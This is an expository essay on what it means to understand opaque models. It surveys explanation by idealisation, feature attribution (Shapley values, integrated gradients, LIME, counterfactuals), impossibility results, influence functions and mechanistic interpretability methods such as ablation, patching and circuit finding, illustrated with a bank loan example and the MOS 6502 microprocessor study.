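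Reasoning from these facts is also an ability, but it may not be a special one. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes an argument by Emily Sullivan that ordinary knowledge already requires abilities. You know that a traffic light is red only if you would have noticed had it been green. Nobody thinks this takes a mysterious power of grasping, and understanding may not take one either.

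Knowing more facts may not be enough for understanding, as an old puzzle by Lewis Carroll illustrates. In his dialogue, a tortoise accepts the premises of an argument but does not draw the conclusion. Achilles adds a further premise, that if the earlier premises are true then so is the conclusion. The tortoise accepts this too, but still does not draw the conclusion. Suppose the clerk has memorised that the program refuses anyone with fewer than 45 points, and that this person has 40. If we add that these two facts together imply a refusal, the clerk can memorise that as well and still not conclude that the program will refuse this person.

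The puzzle shows that no list of facts can give someone who only recites facts the ability to reason from them. But it applies to everything people know, so it does not show that understanding takes a special ability. The most convincing version of the traditional view is that someone who knows enough dependencies, and can reason as people ordinarily do, needs nothing more to understand.

To test that claim, we would need two people who know the same dependencies and reason equally well about other subjects, but only one of whom can handle new cases in this subject. If teaching the other person some additional fact always enabled them to handle new cases too, the traditional view would be right. If they sometimes still couldn't when there was nothing left to teach, understanding would require something more. Strevens's biology student doesn't settle the matter, because a teacher could explain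 why biologists adjust the population. The person who has heard about Kepler's laws is a better candidate, but they also lack some knowledge, because they have not learned the steps of the derivation.

Such a test would be hard to carry out, because we usually find out what people know by asking them to do things. If someone fails on a new case, a defender of the traditional view can always suggest that the person did not really know some dependency. Experiments can measure whether an explanation helps people with new cases, but they would not necessarily show which side is right about why people succeed or fail.

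Philosophers have also asked whether luck affects understanding differently from knowledge. Suppose you ask someone about the fire, and they happen to be the only person in town who would not have told you a plausible falsehood. Pritchard says that you now understand why the house burned down but do not know why, since you could so easily have been misled. Morita (2024), replying to Sullivan, similarly argues that how people acquire a belief matters for knowledge but not in the same way for understanding. Grimm (2006), in *Is Understanding A Species Of Knowledge?*, argues that luck can spoil understanding too. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, studies of people's judgements about these cases have given mixed results. The dispute matters for whether understanding is a form of knowledge, but much less for the clerk, whose problem has nothing to do with luck.

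### Whether an explanation must be true

Someone could have all the inferential abilities Hills describes and still be using a false explanation. Young-earth creationists believe that a great flood carved the Grand Canyon in about a year, and some could no doubt say how a smaller flood would have changed its shape. Strevens says they don't understand the canyon, because their explanation is incorrect. He allows a narrow sense of understanding in which an explanation only has to meet the internal standards for an explanation, but thinks people hardly ever use the word that way.

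Scientists often explain things with models they know are false. The ideal gas model assumes that molecules exert no forces on each other at a distance, some models of evolution assume infinite populations, and many economic models assume perfectly rational people. The philosopher Catherine Elgin concludes that understanding does not always require truth. She compares such models to a paint sample. A sample that differs slightly from the shade called jonquil yellow can still show a customer what jonquil yellow looks like.

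Strevens thinks that these models are correct once we interpret them properly. On his reading, physicists who set the forces between distant molecules to zero are claiming that those forces make no difference to what they want to explain, namely why a gas roughly halves in volume when the pressure on it doubles. That claim is true for ordinary gases. In nitrogen at room temperature and normal pressure, for instance, the attraction between molecules lowers the pressure by only about 0.2 per cent. An economic model that assumes perfect rationality is correct only if people's irrationality makes no difference to what the model explains, and Strevens notes that this is often far from obvious.

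The philosopher Angela Potochnik, whose view is closer to Elgin's, argues that most phenomena have too many interacting causes for any model to represent, so scientists pick out the patterns that interest them and misrepresent the rest. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy suggests that Potochnik and Strevens may disagree less than they seem to, because they are explaining different things. Strevens wants to explain the fact that a gas expanded, while Potochnik wants to explain the behaviour of a particular gas in its container. A model can be exactly right about why the gas expanded and only roughly right about its behaviour as a whole.

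### Simplified explanations of opaque models

Researchers often explain a complicated learned model by building a simpler one that imitates it. One such method, LIME, fits a simple linear equation to the model's behaviour in a limited range of cases, and researchers use the equation to judge which facts about an applicant mattered most. Fleisher (2022), in *Understanding, Idealization, and Explainable AI*, discusses what he calls the rationalization objection to such methods. The equation performs a different calculation from the original model and sometimes gives a different answer, so critics conclude that it does not explain what the model did.

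In *The Pragmatic Turn in Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)*, Páez responds that researchers should aim for understanding and stop requiring their explanations to be strictly true. He thinks explanations of opaque models cannot be true in the traditional sense, and he draws on Elgin's idea of "felicitous falsehoods". He adds that what helps a person to understand depends on their background, and that a doctor or parole officer who uses a model should not have to become a computer scientist.

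Páez drops the requirement that explanations be true partly because many of these models involve randomness, for example in how engineers select data and train them. But a program produced by a partly random process can still apply a fixed rule to every applicant, and claims about that rule can be true or false. Páez also needs some way to tell helpful falsehoods from misleading ones, or we would have to accept the misleading ones too. In *From Explanations to Interpretability and Back*, Räz (2024) worries that explanations may not be objective, because they may depend too heavily on their audience and may not be true. He thinks neither threat can be entirely avoided.

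Fleisher relies on the comparison with science. The ideal gas model also misrepresents its subject and gives slightly wrong answers, yet physicists learn a great deal from it. Fleisher concludes that a simplified model can help us understand the original without matching it perfectly or calculating in a similar way.

Suppose the bank's program follows the rule that approves everyone in group A, but an explanation tool studies only applicants who earn £30,000 or more and produces the points rule. Within that range the two rules always agree, so the explanation correctly tells our applicant what would have secured the loan. But it also wrongly implies that income matters in group A. Someone in group A who earns £20,000 might read the explanation and not apply, although the program would have approved them.

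By Strevens's standard, the points rule is a reasonable idealisation if we only want to know why the program refused our applicant, because the parts it gets wrong made no difference to that refusal. It gives a wrong answer to a regulator who wants to know how the bank treats group A. Fleisher is therefore right that a simplified explanation can be useful even though it describes a different calculation. But physicists can measure the forces they ignore, so they know when the ideal gas model will fail, whereas the applicant has no such way of knowing where the points rule stops matching the program.

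### Understanding the world through a model

Scientists may also want to use a model to understand something else, such as why people default on loans. Sullivan (2022), in *Understanding from Machine Learning Models*, argues that they can do this without knowing much about how the model works. Her main example is a simulation that the economist Thomas Schelling devised to study segregation. Two types of coin on a board stand for two groups of people. If more than 70 per cent of a coin's neighbours are of the other type, it moves to the nearest empty square. The board ends up segregated, even though a coin can be in the minority among its neighbours without moving.

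Someone can learn from Schelling's simulation without knowing whether he used a computer or a chessboard, or which coin moved when. But the simulation alone shows only that mild preferences could produce segregation. To explain why real cities are segregated, researchers needed evidence that people's preferences influence where they live, and even limited evidence came only many years later. Sullivan calls a lack of such evidence link uncertainty, and argues that it limits what scientists can understand from neural networks more than the networks' opacity does. Likewise, even a complete understanding of the bank's program would not show why people default.

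Beisbart is less optimistic about what a network can provide by itself. He considers networks that predict the weather almost as well as a leading conventional model, although their designers used almost no scientific knowledge about it. Suppose such a network correctly predicts a storm. To understand why the storm happened, scientists would need a correct explanation, and they would have to accept it, be justified in accepting it and be able to reason with it. The network might contain an explanation somewhere among its parameters, but scientists typically don't know whether it does, so they can't accept it or use it. Beisbart agrees with Sullivan that scientists can still learn a lot from networks by using them to gather information in a longer investigation and constructing the explanation themselves.

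## Crediting an output to inputs and training examples

The report on our applicant's refusal lists income and postcode as the largest contributors. To produce a list like this, the bank needs an attribution method that gives each input a share of the output. Other attribution methods give shares to training examples or to the model's internal parts.

### Choosing a baseline

An input's share of an output only makes sense relative to a comparison. We can count approval as 1 and refusal as 0, and compare our applicant with someone in group B who earns £50,000. The program approves this person, who differs from the applicant only in income, so income gets a score of −1 and the postcode gets 0. If we instead compare the applicant with someone in group A who earns £30,000, the postcode gets −1 and income gets 0, because that person has exactly 45 points and gets the loan.

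Both sets of scores are correct because each is relative to a different point of comparison, which researchers call the baseline. One refused applicant might wonder why the bank lent to a richer neighbour, and another why it lent to a colleague on the same salary. Common baselines include all inputs set to zero, the population average, and examples drawn from the training data (Sarpong and Commey, 2026, *Local Additive Feature Attribution*). A careless choice can make the scores useless. If the bank compared our applicant with someone in group B who earns nothing, whom the program would also refuse, every score would be 0. Sarpong and Commey argue that every attribution method relies on such assumptions, and they propose a ten-item checklist to help researchers state theirs.

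### Shapley values

The bank could also compare our applicant with someone in group A who earns £50,000. They differ in both inputs, and changing either input alone would not turn the approval into a refusal. Many methods divide the credit in such cases with a formula that Lloyd Shapley published in 1953 for sharing the gains from cooperation among the players in a game.

Let v(S) be the model's output when the inputs in the set S have their actual values and the others have their baseline values. If there are n inputs, the Shapley value of input i is

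φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ],

where the sum covers every set S that leaves out i. We can think of this as starting at the baseline and switching the inputs to their actual values one at a time. When we switch input i, we note how much the output changes. The change may depend on which inputs we have already switched, so we try every possible order and take the average. The fraction in the formula is the proportion of orders in which exactly the inputs in S come before i.

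If we switch our applicant's income first, the program still approves, and switching the postcode then causes the refusal. In the other order, switching the income causes it. Each input therefore gets −0.5.

Shapley values are the only scores with all four of these properties:

- Efficiency, or completeness: the scores add up to the difference between the actual output and the baseline output.
- Symmetry: two inputs that always make the same difference get the same score.
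- Dummy: an input that never makes a difference gets 0.
- Linearity: if a model's output is the sum of two other models' outputs, its scores are the sums of theirs.

*A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (2017), which introduced a popular tool called SHAP, proves a similar theorem using a property called consistency. Consistency means that if a model changes so that an input contributes at least as much as before, whatever the other inputs are, that input's score must not fall. These theorems apply only once someone has chosen v, so they don't make Shapley values the only correct way to assign credit. We have already seen three baselines give three different answers about one refusal.

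### AND and OR

Two very different programs can have the same Shapley values. For example, AND and OR each take two inputs that can be on or off. AND outputs 1 only if both are on, and OR outputs 1 if at least one is on.

| Inputs that are on | AND | OR |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0 | 0 |
| First only | 0 | 1 |
| Second only | 0 | 1 |
| Both | 1 | 1 |

Suppose both inputs are on and the baseline has both off. In AND, the first input raises the output from 0 to 1 only if we switch it on after the second input, so its Shapley value is ½(0 − 0) + ½(1 − 0) = 0.5. In OR, the first input raises the output only if we switch it on before the second input, so its Shapley value is ½(1 − 0) + ½(1 − 1) = 0.5. By symmetry, the second input also gets 0.5 in both programs.

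Someone who sees only these scores can't tell what would happen if the first input were off. AND would output 0, while OR would still output 1. Any method with efficiency and symmetry must give these same scores, because the two inputs play identical roles and their scores have to add up to 1.

Shapley values measure how much each input contributed, on average, to the change from the baseline. They don't show how the program combined the inputs, which the applicant may want to know.

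A score of 0 can also mislead. *Towards Rigorous Explainability by Feature Attribution* (2026) describes models whose SHAP scores give the wrong impression of which inputs matter to a prediction. In our own small example, a program outputs 1 when both inputs are on, 0 when only one is on, and 3 when neither is. We use the average output over the four cases, which is 1, as the baseline. When both inputs are on, the output equals the baseline, so there is no difference to share and both inputs get 0. Yet switching off either input would change the output from 1 to 0.

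### Inputs that go together

When the baseline is a whole population, researchers also have to decide what it means for an input to be absent. Suppose half of the bank's applicants live in group A and earn £50,000, and the other half live in group B and earn £30,000. The program ignores postcodes and approves anyone who earns at least £45,000. The average output is 0.5, and our applicant in group B gets 0.

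The "interventional" approach fills in a missing input by drawing it at random from the population, regardless of the inputs we already know. Income then gets −0.5 and the postcode gets 0. The "conditional" approach averages over people who share the known inputs. Everyone in group B earns £30,000, so once we know the postcode we can predict the refusal. Income and postcode then get −0.25 each, although the program never reads the postcode. Sarpong and Commey note that the two approaches agree only when the inputs are independent of each other.

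Conditional scores could still interest a regulator who wants to know whether decisions differ by postcode. Interventional scores describe the program itself, but calculating them means running it on people who don't exist, such as someone in group A who earns £30,000. *Informative Post-Hoc Explanations Only Exist for Simple Functions* (Günther, Szabados and colleagues, 2025) uses a similar example to show that changing a model's outputs for nonexistent cases can change the scores while every real decision stays the same.

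### Integrated gradients and LIME

Calculating Shapley values exactly can take a very long time, because 30 inputs form more than a billion sets. Integrated gradients is a faster method for models whose output varies smoothly. It moves all the inputs together in a straight line from the baseline b to their actual values x, and keeps track of how sensitive the output is to each input along the way. The score for input i is

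(xᵢ − bᵢ) × ∫₀¹ ∂f/∂xᵢ (b + α(x − b)) dα,

where f is the model and α runs from 0 at the baseline to 1 at the actual input.

To use this method on AND and OR, we need smooth versions of them, such as xy and x + y − xy, which match AND and OR whenever x and y are 0 or 1. For xy, the sensitivity to x is y, which rises from 0 to 1 along the line and averages 0.5. For x + y − xy, the sensitivity to x is 1 − y, which falls from 1 to 0 and also averages 0.5. Integrated gradients therefore gives the same tie as Shapley values. This average doesn't show that the sensitivity to each input rises along the line for AND and falls for OR.

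LIME fits its linear equation to the model's outputs on altered copies of the input, giving more weight to the copies closest to the original. The coefficients are the scores. If we give all four combinations of inputs equal weight, every input scores 0.5 in both programs. If we exclude the case with both inputs off because it is too far from the original, each input scores 1 in AND and 0 in OR. The scores then distinguish the programs, but they no longer add up to the change from the baseline. Each score measures how much the output would change if that input were switched off and the other stayed on.

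Methods therefore disagree in practice. Sarpong and Commey describe a study in which Krishna and colleagues compared six attribution methods on four tasks and found that the median rank correlation between two explanations of the same prediction was below 0.5. Sarpong and Commey think it is usually a mistake to ask which explanation is correct, because the choice depends on which assumptions one prefers. This seems right when nobody has said what the scores are for. But if the applicant wants to know whether £45,000 would have secured the loan, there is a correct answer, and a method can get it wrong.

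### Interaction scores

One way to repair Shapley values is to report the joint effects of inputs separately. *Aumann-SHAP* (2026) describes the Shapley formula as dividing up a set of pots. Each group of inputs has a pot, which holds what the group contributes beyond what the smaller groups inside it contribute. In AND, neither input does anything by itself, so their individual pots hold 0 and the joint pot holds 1. In OR, each individual pot holds 1 and the joint pot holds −1, because the second input adds nothing once the first is on. The Shapley formula splits each pot equally among its members, so each input gets ½ in both programs (0 + ½ in AND and 1 − ½ in OR). Reporting the pots before the split would distinguish the two programs.

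Twenty inputs can form more than a million groups, so researchers often report scores only for individual inputs and pairs. These scores can be identical for programs that treat larger groups differently. For example, suppose a program outputs 1 if three inputs are all on and 0 otherwise. The Shapley–Taylor index, a popular interaction score, gives a third of the credit to each of the three pairs. It gives exactly the same scores to a program that outputs ⅓ when exactly two inputs are on, 1 when all three are on, and 0 otherwise.

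Even the full set of pots covers only mixtures of the actual input and the baseline. Suppose the baseline is someone in group A who earns £50,000. Our two invented loan rules give the same output for that person, our applicant and both mixtures of the two, so every pot is the same for both rules. The rules give different outputs for someone in group A who earns £20,000, but the calculation doesn't include that case.

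### Counterfactual explanations

A counterfactual explanation describes a change to the input that would have changed the decision. It distinguishes AND from OR. When both inputs are 1, switching off one turns AND's output to 0, but we have to switch off both to do the same for OR.

Günther and colleagues separate two versions of this idea. A strong counterfactual is the nearest input that gets a different decision, so no closer input would have changed the decision. If the applicant can change only their income and the strong counterfactual is £45,000, they can infer that £44,000 would not be enough. A weak counterfactual is any input that gets a different decision. Most practical algorithms search near the original input and stop when they find one, so the applicant might be told that £50,000 would be enough without learning that £46,000 would be too.

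From either version, the applicant learns what would have to be different, which may be all they want to know. But the two loan rules produce the same counterfactuals for our applicant, so finding out which rule the program follows requires more cases. *Aumann-SHAP* combines the two approaches by dividing the effect of the change in a counterfactual explanation among the inputs. It can unequally divide an effect that inputs produce jointly, depending on how the output varies between the original input and the counterfactual one.

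### The impossibility theorems

A positive score for income does not guarantee that a little more income would raise the output further, as Bilodeau and colleagues prove in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (2022, published in PNAS in 2024). If a method is complete and linear, and the model could be any member of a moderately rich class, inferring the model's behaviour from the scores may be no better than random guessing. SHAP and integrated gradients are both complete and linear, and neural networks easily form a rich enough class.

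An example with one input shows the idea behind the theorems. Suppose a program gives people a credit score based only on income, with 10 points for a baseline income of £20,000 and 20 points for an applicant's income of £30,000. Completeness requires income to get +10. But the score might rise with every extra pound, or it might peak at 25 points at £28,000 and be falling at £30,000. The attribution is +10 in both cases, so anyone who uses it to predict the effect of a small raise will be wrong in one of them.

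Models with many inputs can have the same problem. If a model adds up a separate function of each input, SHAP and integrated gradients score each input using only its own function, and any of those functions could bend in this way. Bilodeau and colleagues treat questions about a model's behaviour, such as whether more income would raise the output, as statistical tests. A test that uses only the scores cannot guarantee a detection rate higher than its worst-case false-alarm rate.

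The theorems require the class to include functions that can change direction. If the bank knew that its program was a straight line, it could infer from +10 for £10,000 of income that every £1,000 adds a point. The theorems also concern behaviour in a region around the input small enough that the function can behave differently between that region and the baseline. If the applicant asks only how the output differs between £20,000 and £30,000, completeness guarantees the right answer.

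These theorems rule out a general guarantee that the scores will reveal how a model behaves near an input, whether it relies on a spurious input, or what a person should change to get a different decision. They are worst-case results, so they don't show that the scores mislead people about every real network. Completeness and linearity are compatible, since Shapley values have both properties, but *The Attribution Impossibility* (Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads, 2026) wrongly summarises the theorems as showing that the two conflict.

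Bilodeau and colleagues recommend deciding what one wants to know and then running the model repeatedly to find out. For our applicant, the bank could raise the income by £1,000 at a time and would find the answer after 15 runs. This takes more work when a question involves many inputs at once, but it tests the claim the applicant cares about.

### Later results

Later papers have mostly extended these negative results, and several suggest ways around them. *Sum-of-Parts* (2023) notes that the theorems of Bilodeau and colleagues rely on functions with many bends. It proves that separate scores for each input also fail for some very simple functions with a single group of correlated inputs. It therefore scores groups of inputs instead. In AND, for example, the pair could receive the whole credit of 1.

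Günther and colleagues ask how much an explanation reveals about a model beyond its output. They start with all the functions the model might be, then keep only those that would have produced the same output and the same explanation. The explanation is informative if the remaining functions are less flexible as a set, which they measure by how well functions from the set can match random labels.

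By this standard, SHAP scores are uninformative about decision trees of unlimited depth, which sort cases using a series of yes-or-no questions. If a tree uses two continuous inputs, income and age, the SHAP scores for one applicant depend only on the average output and the outputs for people with exactly the same income or age. A deep enough tree can give everyone else almost any output and still produce the same scores. Even when a model just adds up separate functions of its inputs, and SHAP correctly reports each function's contribution for this applicant, those functions could take almost any values at other inputs. Gradients and counterfactual explanations are similarly uninformative if the model could be any differentiable function.

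Explanations are more informative if we know that the model is simple. SHAP scores are informative about trees of limited depth, and counterfactual explanations are informative if there is a limit on how quickly the output can change. A developer could also make an explanation more informative by guaranteeing that it stays roughly the same throughout a region around the applicant. Günther and colleagues conclude that current explanations of single decisions are meaningless without information of this kind. That seems too strong, because an applicant who hears that £45,000 would have secured the loan has learned something true and useful, even though it barely narrows down what the rest of the program could do.

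Caraker and colleagues examine how retraining a bank's model can change SHAP's ranking of its inputs. Their example is a credit model that uses two closely correlated inputs, annual income and the ratio of debt to income. Over 20 training runs that differ only in their random starting point, SHAP can rank income as more important in about half the runs and the debt ratio as more important in the rest. Rankings were unstable in 68 per cent of the 77 public datasets they surveyed.

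Caraker and colleagues prove, with a computer-checked proof, that no method can avoid this problem entirely. If two equally good models rely on the inputs in opposite orders, a ranking that faithfully describes each model must differ between them, so it cannot also be stable. The only way to satisfy both requirements is to leave some inputs unranked. They therefore suggest averaging SHAP scores over at least 25 models and reporting a tie when the inputs are interchangeable.

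The original scores are about one particular program. If the bank used that program to refuse our applicant, the applicant may reasonably want to know which inputs it used. The average over 25 programs instead shows how the bank's method of building programs tends to use its data. That would be more relevant to a regulator who wants to know whether the bank's reliance on income was an accident of training.

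### Influence functions

Scores for inputs cannot explain why a postcode in group A is worth 15 points. For that, the engineer might want to know which old repayment records produced the bonus.

A simple approach for language models is to search the training data for text similar to the model's output. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes OLMoTrace, a tool that finds passages of a model's output that appear word for word in its training data. But a match does not show that the model would have written something else without that document. To test that, researchers would have to remove the document and train the model again, which would take far too much computation to do for every document. Influence functions estimate the result without retraining.

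Let θ* be the parameters that minimise the average loss over n training records. If we give record m a small extra weight ε, the best parameters shift slightly. At the new minimum, the gradient of the training loss plus ε times the gradient of the record's own loss must equal zero. Differentiating this condition with respect to ε gives

dθ/dε = −H⁻¹ ∇L(m, θ*),

where L(m, θ*) is the model's loss on record m, and H, the Hessian, is the matrix of second derivatives of the training loss. For some quantity M that we care about, such as the program's output for our applicant, the influence of the record is therefore

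−∇M(θ*)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(m, θ*).

Removing the record corresponds to setting ε to −1/n.

Suppose the bank has ten records, each of which would set group A's bonus to some value a if the model were trained on it alone. Each record's loss is (w − a)², so training on all ten sets the bonus w to the average of their values, which is 15. One record has a = 33. Its gradient is 2(15 − 33) = −36 and the Hessian is 2, so dw/dε is 18. Removing this record corresponds to ε = −0.1, so the influence function predicts that the bonus would fall by 1.8, to 13.2. Retraining on the other nine records lowers it to 13. The prediction is slightly wrong because it assumes that the bonus changes linearly with the record's weight.

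The gradient measures how hard a record pushes on the parameters, and the inverse Hessian converts that push into a movement. The more steeply the loss curves, the more firmly the rest of the data hold a parameter in place, so the same push would move the bonus twice as far if the loss curved half as steeply. A handful of records from group B could therefore have a large effect, since there may be little else to hold the relevant parameters in place. When there are many parameters, the inverse Hessian also accounts for how moving one changes the best values of the others.

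### Why researchers approximate them

The Hessian of a model with a billion parameters has a billion billion entries, so it is far too large to store, let alone invert. According to Barez and colleagues, the original formula also works poorly for neural networks because training rarely stops exactly at a minimum, and because the Hessian may have no inverse, or only a numerically unstable one.

Researchers often replace the Hessian with a damped Gauss–Newton matrix, a similar matrix that always has an inverse. The new formula estimates how the parameters would respond to extra weight on a record if the model also had to stay close to its current parameters and predictions. The result might differ from how the model would have turned out if it had never seen the record.

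The new matrix is just as large, so researchers approximate it too. A method called K-FAC ignores connections between layers and treats the activity entering a layer as independent of the gradients flowing back to it. For a layer with 1,000 inputs and 1,000 outputs, it stores 2 million numbers instead of a trillion.

Other methods avoid the matrix. TracIn uses saved copies of the model from different points in training. If a record's gradient points in a similar direction to the gradient for a test case, training on the record should reduce the loss on that case, so TracIn adds up how closely the two gradients agree across the saved copies. The datamodels method trains many models on random subsets of the data, then fits a linear equation that predicts a model's output based on which records it was trained on. TRAK approximates this with a few trained models.

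### Checking against retraining

Researchers can check any of these methods by removing random subsets of the training data, retraining the model each time, and comparing its outputs with the method's predictions. *Revisiting Data Attribution for Influence Functions* (2025) describes the usual measure, the linear datamodeling score, which is the rank correlation between the predicted and actual outputs. A score of 1 means the method ordered the subsets perfectly, and 0 means it did no better than chance.

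The measure assumes that the influence of a subset is the sum of its members' influences. This assumption can fail in the same way as scores for OR. If two records are identical and either alone is enough to teach the model something, removing one changes nothing, but removing both could change a great deal.

Until recently, most methods did badly on this test for large networks. *MAGIC* (Ilyas and Engstrom, 2025) calculates the influence function exactly by differentiating through every step of training. When the researchers removed random 1 per cent subsets of a small image classifier's training data, MAGIC's predictions had a correlation of 0.96 with the results of retraining, compared with 0.25 for earlier methods. In the same test on the fine-tuning data of Gemma-2B, a language model with about two billion parameters, MAGIC reached 0.97, while earlier methods were no better than chance.

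MAGIC achieves this partly by narrowing the question. Training usually involves random choices, such as the initial parameters and the order of the data, so the same records can produce different models. Earlier methods estimate the average effect of training a new model without a given record. Ilyas and Engstrom keep the random choices fixed and estimate how this particular model would have turned out without the record. Their method also requires training to respond smoothly to small changes in the records' weights, and ordinary training often needs some adjustment to do so.

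Lee, Pokhrel and colleagues (2026), in *MathaMAGICal*, found that MAGIC can fail over a long training run. They trained small language models from scratch on a mixture of web text and arithmetic. The models practised multiplying and then adding, and were tested on adding and then multiplying. For a model with 86 million parameters, MAGIC produced numbers too large for the computer to represent, so about 45 per cent of the scores had no usable value after some 30,000 steps. When Lee and colleagues limited the size of these numbers, every score became usable, but the scores' correlation with the results of retraining was only about 0.2, which they could not distinguish from chance.

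The method worked much better over short periods. For a model with 152 million parameters, the correlations were between 0.86 and 0.99 in four 100-step periods before, during and after the model learned the skill. Comparing gradients at a single point in training gave correlations near zero.

Even the accurate scores applied only to one training run. When Lee and colleagues changed the random seed, the batch size or the learning algorithm, the new rankings of individual blocks of text barely correlated with the old ones. If the same is true of the bank's program, shuffling the data differently might have made the record that most affected the bonus matter very little.

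Patterns across whole categories of data were more reliable. Worked examples of arithmetic were over-represented among both the most helpful and the most harmful blocks in every run. Their average score was close to zero, but removing all of them had a large effect. Models that continued training without them solved none of the 200 test problems, whereas models that lost the same amount of randomly chosen data solved 148 on average. The worked examples used the same format as the test, so the models may have lost familiarity with the format as well as some of their ability to do arithmetic.

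It is not yet clear when the more elaborate methods are worth using. *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution* (2026) describes conflicting results, in which BM25, a standard keyword-search formula, beats gradient-based methods on some benchmarks and loses to them on others.

If the engineer learns that one record raised the bonus from 13 to 15, they have what Skow calls a second-level reason, because the record helps explain why the applicant's postcode counted against the applicant. But the engineer again has a list of contributors without an account of how they combined. In the example with ten records, we can explain the bonus of 15 by adding that training takes an average. Nobody has such a short account of how a large network turns millions of records into its parameters.

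## Tracing causes inside the network

The engineer might use an influence function to find the old records that produced the 15-point bonus and still not know how the finished program applies it. To find out, they can experiment on the program's internal parts, just as the bank can change an applicant's income on the form and run the program again.

### Ablation and patching

Suppose the program contains an income unit, which outputs the applicant's income in thousands, and a postcode unit, which outputs 15 for group A and 0 for group B. The program adds the two outputs and approves the applicant if the sum is at least 45.

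Ablation removes a part's contribution. The simplest version, described in *Dissecting Jet-Tagger Through Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026), sets the part's output to zero and measures its importance by the resulting drop in performance. If the engineer ablates the postcode unit, someone in group A who earns £35,000 falls from 50 points to 35 and loses the loan. But our applicant lives in group B, so the unit already outputs 0 and ablating it doesn't change their score.

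Patching replaces a part's activity with activity from another input. The engineer could run the program on someone in group A who earns £30,000, save the postcode unit's output of 15, and insert it while the program processes our applicant. The score rises from 30 to 45 and the applicant gets the loan. Researchers often report such a result as the share of the gap between the two runs that the patch closes:

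(patched output − original output) / (other input's output − original output).

Measured on the score, the postcode unit gets (45 − 30)/(45 − 30) = 1. The income unit gets 0, because both people earn £30,000.

Ablation compares the unit's activity with 0 and patching compares it with 15, so they give different results for our applicant. Choosing a replacement value therefore raises the same problem as choosing a baseline for attribution scores. Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference*, note that patching results can also depend on how researchers measure the output.

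Some researchers ablate a part by editing the parameters behind it. *A Theory of Conditional Collapse under Low-Rank Weight-Space Ablations* (2026) points out that this changes every later run of the network, whereas a patch changes only one. If the engineer deleted the postcode unit's weights, every later applicant from group A would lose the 15 points.

### Assembling a circuit

Researchers combine many such experiments to find a circuit. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026) divides the work into two phases. Researchers first look for the smallest set of parts responsible for a behaviour, then try to explain what each part does.

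A well-known circuit in language models completes sentences such as "Anna and Tom went to the shop, and Tom gave a book to", where the right next word is "Anna". If we change the second "Tom" to "Anna", the right next word becomes "Tom". Researchers can patch activity between these two sentences, one part of the model at a time, and keep the parts that shift its prediction from one name towards the other. They can then ablate everything else and check that the model still predicts the right name. The parts of this circuit are attention heads, which move information from one word's position to another's. Some detect which name appears twice, and others copy the remaining name.

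The patching results would show only which heads matter. Saying that those heads "detect" or "copy" something belongs to the second phase and needs further evidence. Even the first phase may not give a unique result, since *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (Méloux, Portet and colleagues, 2025) found several circuits that could reproduce the same behaviour in small networks.

### A chip with a known design

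Neuroscientists have long tried to infer what a part of the brain does from what happens when it is damaged. *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?* (Jonas and Kording, 2017) tested this approach and several others on a system that engineers already understood, the MOS 6502. This 1970s chip ran the Apple I and, in a nearly identical version, an Atari games console. Another team had photographed the chip under a microscope and mapped the connections between its 3,510 transistors, or tiny electrical switches. The resulting simulation was accurate enough to run the original games.

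Jonas and Kording treated three games, Donkey Kong, Space Invaders and Pitfall, as the chip's behaviours. They disabled each transistor in turn by forcing it to stay on, and started each game. If a game never drew its first frame, they counted the transistor as necessary for that game.

| Games that failed | Number of transistors |
|---|---|
| All three | 1,560 |
| Two | 200 |
| One | 186 |
| None | 1,565 |

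(The published counts add up to one more than the number of transistors.)

The chip repeatedly fetches an instruction from memory, decodes it and carries it out, for example by adding two numbers. Its transistors form simple circuits that do the same job whichever game is running, so Jonas and Kording call it grossly misleading to conclude that one of them is a "Donkey Kong transistor". A neuroscientist who found 186 brain cells that were each necessary for only one behaviour might draw the same kind of conclusion, that the cells were specialised for those behaviours.

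One such circuit adds two binary digits and outputs a sum digit and a carry. For 1 + 1, the sum digit is 0 and the carry is 1. Suppose a damaged transistor leaves the carry stuck at 0. The circuit will make a mistake only when both digits are 1. If Donkey Kong needs that carry to start up and Pitfall doesn't, the transistor will seem specialised for Donkey Kong. The experiment correctly shows that the game depends on the transistor, but nobody could infer from this that the transistor helps to add.

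The other methods did little better. Some transistors switched at rates that closely tracked the brightness of the most recently displayed pixel, although they had no direct role in setting it. An analysis of the wiring sorted the transistors into several types, but the chip has only one physical type. The average activity of neighbouring transistors showed rhythms like those in brain recordings, but these were by-products of the computation. One analysis correctly identified the chip's clock signal and the signal that switches it between reading and writing memory, but Jonas and Kording thought these findings revealed little about how the chip processes information.

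More data would not have solved the problem, because the researchers could already record and alter every transistor. They suggest that better experiments might have helped. For example, if the chip had repeated one arithmetic operation at every step, they could have connected each failure to that operation. Knowing in advance that such chips contain adding circuits would also have helped, because they could then have searched for one.

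All of this is consistent with the view that understanding is knowledge of causes. An engineer who understands the adding circuit knows that its carry depends on both digits, which is also a causal fact. The experiment shows that people can know exactly which parts are necessary for a behaviour and still lack the causal knowledge they need to understand it, but it doesn't show that causal knowledge is insufficient for understanding.

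### Objections to the comparison

The study divided neuroscientists. According to Science News' *What Donkey Kong can tell us about how to study the brain*, some of the audience at an early presentation loved it, while others said it took the analogy too far and attacked a straw man. The neuroscientist Terrence Sejnowski called the comparison "provocative, but misleading". Unlike a chip, a brain does not respond in the same way every time. It also has many circuits that can take over when others fail, and its connections change as it learns, whereas a chip's wiring stays the same whatever program it runs. Because the brain evolved and a small team of engineers designed the chip, Sejnowski saw no reason to expect the same methods to work on both. Anthony Zador, another neuroscientist, thought the study expressed what most thoughtful people in the field already believed.

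Sejnowski's objections seem to show that methods could fail on a chip and still succeed on a brain. But some of the differences between the two should make the brain harder to study. If another circuit can take over from a damaged one, researchers who damage one circuit at a time may see no effect. Jonas and Kording make a similar point, adding that the chip is smaller, simpler and free of random variation.

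Like the chip, a trained neural network usually has fixed connections while in use, and researchers can rerun it on the same input as often as they like. But as with the brain, nobody designed its internal organisation, and it may contain a lot of redundancy.

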